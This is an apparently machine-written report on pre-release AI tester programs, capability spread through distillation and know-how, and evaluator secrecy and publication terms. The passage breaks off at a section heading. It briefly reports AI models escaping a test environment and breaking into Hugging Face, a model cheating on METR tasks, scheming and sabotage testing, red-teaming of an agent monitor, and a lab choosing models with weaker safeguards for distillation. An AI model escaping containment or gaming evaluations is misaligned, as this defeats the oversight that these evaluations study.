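# How early testers spread the capabilities of unreleased AI models, and whether the rules count it as deployment

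## What is a pre-release tester program, and who is admitted?

A pre-release tester program lets people outside an AI developer use a model that is not generally available. Some testers look for faults, some measure dangerous abilities, and some use the model for their ordinary work. The model counts as unreleased until it is generally available, even if hundreds of organisations already use it. Its new abilities may spread from these testers to people the developer did not choose.

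Project Glasswing is among the best documented of these programs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced it on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available because of the model's skill at breaking software. In the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected less careful people to gain such abilities before long, and wanted defenders to patch important software first.

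Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. It started with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google was also a launch partner, so the first outsiders to use Mythos Preview included a direct competitor in building AI models. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 and added approximately 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare now better represented. A successful attack on the new members' code could do serious damage, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the company did not specify those requirements.

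Members use the model for defence. They search their own and open-source code for flaws, probe compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests (attacks on their own systems to find weak points). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). Anthropic calls the arrangement a "gated research preview" in *Claude Project Glasswing*. A plainer term is limited release, which means giving a chosen group access to a model for real work, whether or not general release is planned.

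Safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can do with a model) are also looser for members. Developers describe them in a system card, a public report that also covers the model's abilities and tests. According to *Project Glasswing*, an outside digest of the Mythos Preview system card, automated classifiers monitor members' exchanges for misuse but do not block them.

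The project had no fixed end. On 6 October Anthropic moved its members into one tier of a wider Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in the line, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic offers the Fable models to make Mythos-level abilities more broadly available, with safeguards over the risky areas. The vetted organisations therefore now have the same underlying model as the public, and their access differs mostly in that certain safeguards are absent.

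### People who come to test the model

Most older programs admit outsiders to examine a model. The best-known method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recruits individual specialists, academic groups and firms that sell red-teaming. They work in campaigns, each focused on one model, system or issue, so they get access for a particular task. OpenAI may give them a model with no safeguards, some safeguards, or the full set that the public will get. A raw early version reveals the underlying risk, but it is harder to use and generally less capable than the finished model, so the earliest testers do not necessarily see the most of what the model can do.

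OpenAI also asks experts to try a model on problems from their own field. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a panel of experts for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

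Independent evaluation organisations often get deeper access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested pre-release checkpoints (saved states from development) of the same model for strategic deception and sabotage (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Much of the skill in such work lies in elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and methods that get a model to show its full ability. The work does not always precede a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models in an exercise that METR designed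 to repeat periodically, regardless of release dates.

Safety researchers without a contract have sometimes been able to apply. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to build new evaluations for its next models, or to create controlled demonstrations of how those models could cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. The invitation did not specify how long access would last or promise a version without safeguards.

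Government evaluators test for many of the same dangers. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (both since renamed) among its outside testers. It also reported that third-party assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety test GPT-5 with and without safeguards. An American executive order of June 2026 envisages up to 30 days of government vetting before a public release.

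Embedded evaluators, the newest kind of tester, are outside reviewers who work inside the developer's offices or systems. They work there to see what a remote login cannot show, above all internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for its own work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) takes the standard to be access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The first stays were short. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Embedded evaluators do not always get to use the model, and those at OpenAI could not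 query the one involved at all.

### People who come to use it

Commercial customers want an early model for their own work and products, and their access usually comes with safeguards on. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, only about 20 customers approved by the US government could use it. OpenAI did not name them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), the company paired the model with stronger safeguards and expected to widen access within weeks. It treated the interval as a testing period. Testing and use can overlap in this way because a customer who runs real work through a model also produces evidence about it.

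The largest named groups of testers are now security partners, the kind Glasswing admits. On 21 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited-access pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release. Six weeks later, Google followed the pilot with the Fairwind Program, built around a newer model in the same line. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 participating partners and said that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms get priority. Member organisations agree to restrict the model to employees on their internal cybersecurity,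 incident response or penetration testing teams, and to use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

Finally, a developer can release a model to the public under a false name. Anyone can use it, but outsiders don't know who made it. MindStudio, a software vendor and a weak source, describes a model called Horizon Alpha that appeared anonymously on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many developers, and prompted guesses about its maker. People try to identify such models by fingerprinting, which means using characteristic behaviour to work out which model wrote a text or runs behind a service. The developer decides how long the model stays up and can treat ordinary use as a test. Users have no reliable way of knowing which safeguards are in place.

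### How early access changed between 2022 and 2026

OpenAI says its external red-teaming began in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image generator. For GPT-4, a later language model, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and how a model might act autonomously or seek power. It has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since then. In those years, outsiders usually tested a model before its public release.

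Mythos Preview departed from that order because Anthropic planned no general release to follow. OpenAI and Google also held models back, though more provisionally. OpenAI meant its restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol to last weeks. On 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Early access had become a way of distributing a model. Glasswing included about 50 organisations in April and about 200 after the June expansion, and Fairwind included over 650 by September.

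AI companies, meanwhile, began to bring in evaluators earlier in a model's development. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had made a similar pledge first, and on 18 September it announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would supply embedded evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company wrote that such evaluators can "watch models take shape in training". On 22 September OpenAI announced a plan for outside groups to assess models during training and evaluation, instead of only before launch. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access.

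OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) lists the partners as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training checkpoints. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but judged it well short of Altman's promise, and others agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Her complaint about oversight seems right to me, because evaluators who cannot hear staff talk will miss things. However, the same restrictions also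 reduce the information an evaluator could take outside the company.

Deployment means making a model available for use, but each law and company framework defines its limits differently, so whether any of these programs counts depends on which one applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses the test of "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A biologist who spends a few days trying to misuse a model and a bank that scans its code with one for months are both outsiders using an unreleased model, but it is not obvious that one rule should treat them alike.

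### How capabilities spread: access, outputs and knowledge

Capability diffusion is the spread of a model's capabilities to people other than its developer. It can happen through access to the model, through its outputs, or through knowledge about it.

Access spreads when someone the developer did not admit uses the model. Security programs are vulnerable to this because they mostly admit whole organisations rather than individual users. "About 200 organisations" could mean a few hundred users or many thousands. Google's rule about internal security teams is meant to address this by specifying which of each member's staff may log in.

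Outputs are the text, code, patches and bug reports that a model produces. Some outputs have to leave the program for it to be useful. For example, a repair to open-source software protects nobody until the maintainers publish it. But someone who collects enough outputs can attempt distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. OpenAI's contracts with assessors class the outputs of non-public models as confidential.

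Knowledge includes both what a model can do and how to get it to do it. People can gain this knowledge without using the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the company's methods and results for worst-case misuse instead of running the experiments themselves. Embedded evaluators also pick up knowledge, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main risks of working onsite, and suggest supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators take away, and contractual cooling-off periods.

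Much of this spread is deliberate. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do, and Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the companies in Glasswing were to share what they learned. Testers with privileged access can also learn less than one would expect. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regarded no version of the figure as robust.

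The three routes also differ in how far a developer can undo the spread. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily took Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, offline to comply with a government directive. That stopped people from using the model, but it couldn't undo the spread of bug reports already sent or effective prompting techniques engineers had already learned.

Calling this channel unmanaged is a stronger claim than saying that things sometimes leak. It means that nobody tracks, limits or answers for what spreads through it. Tracking means recording who used the model and what it produced. Limits can be technical, such as filters, or contractual, such as publication review, which gives a developer the right to see, cut or approve what a tester publishes. Answering for the spread means that an identifiable person or organisation bears the consequences when a limit fails.

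Access to the Mythos programs is clearly managed in this sense. Anthropic vets the organisations and, by default, requires 30 days' retention of data from Mythos models for safety monitoring. These measures do much less to control the spread of techniques that partners teach each other, and Glasswing encourages partners to share best practices. A program can therefore tightly control who logs in while having very little control over what its members tell other people.

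## What can outsiders learn or copy from a model they may only query?

Testers rarely hold a model's weights, which would let them run the model on their own machines, strip out its refusals and retrain it for any purpose. Instead, they send prompts to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company's, and get back text, code or actions. They can't copy the model itself that way, but they can learn that some task is now possible and how to get a model to do it. They may also leave with outputs that someone could use to train another model.

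### Knowing that something can be done

Researchers choose what to work on partly by guessing which problems they can solve. News that someone has solved a problem removes much of the guesswork (the demonstration effect), even if the solution stays secret.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries came from the companies' internal testing of unreleased models and involved no outside testers. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

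A rival can still learn a lot from the announcement. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in one company's software. Two labs found them separately, which makes a lucky accident less likely. The newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards body, don't share them, which narrows the search to older schemes. Most importantly, existing AI models can find them. The companies seem to expect others to follow, since they noted that other countries have research labs too. They also moved up their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

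Others reacted before the two companies published their statement. On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other American agencies told organisations to speed up the same move, citing AI models that solve hard mathematical problems as one reason. The next day a Bitcoin security consortium backed by BlackRock and Coinbase asked the government and technology companies to share the findings with Bitcoin's developers, according to bloomingbit's *Bitcoin Security Alliance Urges US to Share AI Cryptanalysis Findings* (2026). *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears*, from a minor outlet, reports that Bitcoin traded near $59,500 that morning and below $41,000 two days later.

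These reactions came from investors and defenders, and they don't show that any rival lab changed its research plans. An attacker who changed plans would have good reason to keep quiet. Better evidence on rivals comes from older cases, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the four-minute mile. After Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team knew the design only in outline, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day the team published its own system. The team's system had an average accuracy score of about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs also followed OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, with their own within months, and some used several times less computing power to train theirs.

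Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubts that such copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it. The o1 case is an imperfect guide to tester programs because rivals could use o1 themselves.

Testers probably add little to the demonstration effect, because developers advertise their best results. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) discussed an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics and was still months from release. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, describing in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) how its researchers had used the model to attack HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither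 attack affected systems in use, which presumably made them easier to publish than the December findings.

Testers know some things the public doesn't. They may hear of a new ability weeks before the developer announces it, and they see where the model fails. Developers have less reason to publicize failures, and a competitor could save a lot of money by learning which approaches still don't work.

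### Knowing how to get it done

A model's best performance often depends on the person using it. A security team with early access might learn how to divide a large program into pieces that the model can handle, which tools to connect, how long to let it run, and how to check whether a reported flaw is real. An engineer can take this elicitation know-how to another job without copying any files.

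The value to other people of advice drawn from a model's reasoning depends on whether it works with other models, and hardly anyone has measured that. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned a stronger model's reasoning on programming problems into written advice, then added the advice to the prompts of four other models, which answered without extended reasoning. Each model was tested on four kinds of task. The advice helped in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and 10 of the gains were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.5 percentage points.

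So advice drawn from one model can help another, but the gain is modest, and the setting differs from that of a tester program. The advice came from a model's reasoning rather than a team's experience, and the tasks were short. A team that spends months using a model on a real codebase could learn far more than a paragraph of advice can convey, or it could learn habits that suit only that model.

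Criminal use gives a rougher idea of how fast working methods spread. In November 2025, Anthropic documented how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised AI agents to carry out cyberattacks with little human help. By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated worked this way, from state services to lone individuals, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anyone can download software that reproduces much of the set-up. These attackers used generally available models, and some may have developed the method independently. Still, an advanced group's way of working became common in less than a year.

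Users of Mythos have already published some of the know-how they gained from it. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, an online reading list, includes accounts by the security firm XBOW, the team that hardened the Firefox browser, and Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure. Such accounts help defenders, as well as anyone else who reads them and has a capable enough model.

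That last condition delays the effect more than it prevents it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined index of ability. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. If those figures held for security work, techniques that Glasswing members worked out in April 2026 would become useful with a downloadable model between August 2026 and February 2027. Newer models may also need less skill to use, which would make some of the know-how out of date by the time outsiders could apply it.

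### Training another model on the outputs

Distillation goes further, because it transfers some of one model's ability to another. The developer of the second model (the student) writes or collects a large set of problems, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), and keeps the good answers. The developer then trains the student on these, adjusting its weights until it tends to produce similar text when given similar problems.

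In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A customer who can only send queries doesn't get those probabilities, so the student has to learn from finished text, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers also use stronger models to clean their training data and to grade a student's attempts while it learns by trial and error.

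Distillation can work with few examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Most efforts use more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Another with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the model being trained also has to be large enough to learn from the examples.

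A few thousand examples from one model can be enough to teach another a narrow skill. *PassNet* (2026) trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 3,899 records of Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing code to make other AI models run faster. The open model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, close to the 0.410 of frontier models.

What the teacher model shows matters as much as the number of examples. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used small versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to teach a much smaller open model. On school-level word problems, the student got 3% right after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked reasoning. The gap was much smaller on harder competition problems, where the student got 11% right with answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning. Training on summaries of the reasoning generally produced scores between the two.

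Developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning partly for this reason. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) treats standard distillation as infeasible when the reasoning is hidden, and develops methods that learn from a model's visible actions instead. Among testers, an evaluator such as METR, which saw the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore has more instructive material per page than most commercial customers, though probably much less of it.

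People who train models disagree about how much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that these outputs mostly give the student a head start, and that the large gains come afterwards, when it practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek had already shown that a model can learn to reason this way without any examples from a teacher, though less efficiently. Lambert adds that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

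Anthropic takes the threat more seriously. It reported in September that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than Chinese labs had collected from Claude. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the report gives no figures for these experiments, though the *PassNet* result supports the first claim for a narrow task.

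The sceptics' argument is also weaker for an unreleased model than for a public one. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert suggests that distillation helps most when a student model enters a field where it has little ability of its own. A model that finds software flaws no public model can find would be well suited to teaching such a student.

### Has anyone distilled a model from a tester program?

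No public case shows outsiders copying an unreleased model by querying it. Anthropic's September report covers distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs, all against generally available models. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the time of the report, Anthropic had observed no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

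Only one misuse case in the report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to obtain Fable's cyber skills before releasing its own model, GLM 5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable is generally available, so this was not a leak from a tester program.

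The case suggests that safeguards can protect a model from distillation as well as from ordinary misuse. Project Glasswing's classifiers do not block members' requests, so an outsider who got hold of a member's account would not face the safeguard that stopped Zhipu.

Anthropic might also miss some attempts. It says members can reach Mythos Preview directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CNAS warns that a developer may see little or nothing of what customers do on such services, because the cloud companies promise to keep inputs and outputs private. The 30-day retention rule for Mythos models may partly solve this problem. But "none observed" is weaker evidence that no attempts occurred when customers can reach the model through four companies.

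### How much output could Glasswing's credits buy?

Anthropic's $100 million in credits roughly limits how much output members could collect at its expense. The credits would buy 800 billion tokens if members spent them all on output at $125 per million tokens. Members could exceed this by paying for further use themselves. Prices have also fallen since, and the same credits would buy 2.5 trillion tokens at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for output from Mythos 5.2.

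Eight hundred billion tokens of training data is 200 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and 40 times the 20 billion tokens of example answers that Lambert's institute used to train its Olmo 3 model.

The real figure must be much lower, because input is billed too, at $25 per million tokens, and a model that searches a large codebase for flaws reads far more than it writes. If it reads *r* tokens for each one it writes, a million output tokens cost 125 + 25*r* dollars, including the input.

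| Tokens read per token written | Output that $100 million buys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 billion |
| 1 | 667 billion |
| 10 | 267 billion |
| 50 | 73 billion |

No single member has all of this either. Split evenly among about 200 organisations, even the full 800 billion tokens would come to only 4 billion each. Much of that would be bug reports, patches and failed searches on the member's own code, which would be poor material for general training. Members may also be paying for some reasoning output that they see only in summary.

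Contracts and monitoring further reduce how much of a model's output outsiders can use. AI companies' terms of service have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models. A member that broke such a term would risk losing its access, damaging its reputation and probably being sued. It would also have to send many unusual requests to a model that Anthropic monitors for misuse. Security partners like JPMorganChase have little to gain from copying the model. Google, as a competitor, has more use for the outputs, but it also has strong models of its own to learn from.

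*PassNet*, however, used 3,899 training records of at most about 256,000 tokens each. Together they held at most about 1 billion tokens, or roughly one eight-hundredth of the ceiling. A member could collect enough to teach a model a narrow skill without using an unusual share of the credits. Whether anyone does so depends much more on contracts, monitoring and motive than on how many tokens Anthropic gives away.

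A rival that only wants a large volume of output can get it more easily from released models. Alibaba's campaign drew on models that anyone can buy access to, and at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it alone would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, well above the Glasswing ceiling.

### Which route matters most?

For tester programs, elicitation know-how probably matters most. Developers already publicize what their models can do, so testers add little to that. Distillation could do more harm in a single case, but it requires bulk collection, which a developer might notice, and it would breach a tester's contract. Know-how spreads through ordinary conversation, which Glasswing encourages, and it also helps people who can't train a model.

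The evidence for this ranking is thin. The only measured result on know-how is of small gains on short programming tasks. It is also uncertain how much distillation helps rival labs. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A direct test would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

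The know-how that testers gain from working with a model would be much cheaper to study. Researchers could give the same public model to two similar security teams, one of which had spent months working with Mythos, and count the real flaws each team found.

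## What do testers promise to keep secret, and what may they publish?

Know-how spreads through conversation, and a developer's main way to limit this is to make people promise to keep quiet. The promise can cover the model's existence, its outputs, the test results, or anything else a tester learns about the company. Developers ask different testers for quite different promises, and much more is public about what evaluators agree to than about what customers agree to.

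### Keeping the model itself secret

A researcher who tried GPT-4 before its release says they signed a non-disclosure agreement that covered even the existence of the testing program. OpenAI didn't advertise the program, and the researcher thought that only five to ten people took part. OpenAI has since released the researcher from the agreement. The researcher gave this account in a comment on an internet forum and admits having no proof.

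If the account is right, the agreement protected a product launch but also kept testers from publicly warning about the model. They couldn't admit to having seen it, and a warning would have revealed the program. They could still tell the developer, which might or might not act.

METR has similar secrecy rules for unreleased models, which it described in February (METR, 2026). It gives each non-public model it receives from a developer an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. By default, they don't name the developer either. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation may generate or read its outputs.

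The rules also cover accidental disclosures. METR warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because a few honest denials would show by elimination which models they do have. It also lists easy mistakes, such as letting calendar entries appear on meeting-room screens, talking in rooms with poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about subjects where staff may have inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

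One METR rule covers what staff may say about models' capabilities. They may say that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests if they use only public information. METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab has a model close to being able to do a certain task, except in official communication. If someone who has seen unreleased models made such a remark, rivals would learn what is still out of reach. The rule's drawback is that it also keeps this information from the public.

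METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, which suggests that even these rules don't prevent all of them. METR has an unusually strong reason to be careful, because it can't do this work without the developers' trust. A power company that uses Mythos to check its own code has much less reason to make its engineers practice keeping secrets.

### What customers and security partners agree to

OpenAI's contracts make assessors' outputs confidential. That suits someone writing a report, but it would defeat the purpose of a security program, whose members have to pass on bug reports and patches. Google's Fairwind Program instead restricts who gets access and what they may use it for, and Anthropic encourages Glasswing members to share what they learn.

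A word like "confidential" in a contract doesn't settle what a tester may do with an output, because the rights to own it, publish it and train on it are separate. A customer could own a bug report and still have promised not to show it to anyone. A customer could also be free to publish the report but not to train a model on it, since AI companies' ordinary terms of service bar customers from using outputs to build competing models.

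Ownership matters most to testers who build something lasting, such as the evaluations OpenAI sought from safety researchers in its early-access program. A good evaluation is useful for years, including on other companies' models. But OpenAI's invitation included no terms on who would own the work, what researchers had to keep confidential, or what would happen if they broke the rules. Applicants had to decide whether to write a proposal without knowing whether they could publish the results.

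Little is public about the penalties for breach in any of these programs. A developer can presumably sue or cut off access. Losing access is probably the greater threat to an evaluator, because its work depends on developers trusting it with unreleased models.

If elicitation know-how is the most important thing that spreads, these arrangements seem lopsided, because the tightest secrecy applies to people who have had less practice with the model. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release (METR, 2026), while Glasswing members have had months to use Mythos models on real codebases.

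A reasonable explanation is that evaluators see things customers don't, including raw reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards and data about how the company trains its models. A rival developer would find these more useful than a bank's tips on searching for bugs, though an attacker might well prefer the tips. The terms suggest that developers worry more about rivals than about attackers, at least when they write contracts for evaluators.

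### Who approves an evaluator's report?

Publication review can range from checking a draft for trade secrets to vetoing the whole report. METR usually publishes its findings with a note on the agreement it worked under, and the agreements described in these notes cover most of that range.

Earlier agreements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked about redactions, and Lucas Sato of METR listed them: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check this.

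METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot exercise in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR also sent them all a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. This weakens the report more than the redactions do. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left when it saw what the report was likely to find. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, silent exits also remove the least flattering evidence first.

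METR also acknowledged informal pressures on what it published. It objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and it tried not to prompt striking comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but no contract required this restraint, and a better contract wouldn't remove it.

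Three of METR's agreements from 2026 compare as follows.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | Remove or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | That Anthropic had this right and METR approved the final version |
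| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and which ones mattered to the findings |

The terms didn't improve steadily over the year. In September, Anthropic had more say over the wording than any company had in the spring. But that text was for Anthropic's own system card, and a company will naturally want to edit a document it publishes under its own name.

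Money can also influence what an evaluator is willing to publish. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Constantin puts the payments at $1 billion or more over five years and notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator with that much business at stake might soften a report even if it were completely free to publish.

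### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that published findings would expose trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

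One of the two people described measures under discussion to prevent this. Company employees might watch embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said a harder problem is that the information a company considers its most valuable property can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Even people who negotiate in good faith will then argue about redactions.

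The talks were moving quickly when the Reuters story appeared. According to Stan's (2026) account of that story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

According to Stan, both companies disputed only part of the description. Anthropic told Reuters that it didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said established evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, while newer firms need Anthropic to review and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

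Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, since a firm that misreads an unfamiliar system could publish a bad mistake. But a right to sign off a report goes well beyond correcting errors. That right would presumably also cover Accenture, which began its first embedded work for Anthropic this autumn. Anthropic would then have the most control over the evaluator it also pays.

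Reuters also saw one of the contracts. Stan writes that, according to this contract, the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Read literally, that would mean developers had given up the protection they were fighting for, on terms far more permissive than any METR has described. The rest of the reporting would fit better with a clause that allowed evaluators to publish their conclusions without consent, or one that *barred* them from publishing confidential details without it. Stan's one-sentence paraphrase is not enough evidence that any evaluator may publish a developer's secrets.

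Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it had kept some information private because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, as with details of computing power and training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require METR to redact sensitive findings. METR could therefore publish a report, but Anthropic could limit the evidence in it.

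### The report with most of its evidence removed

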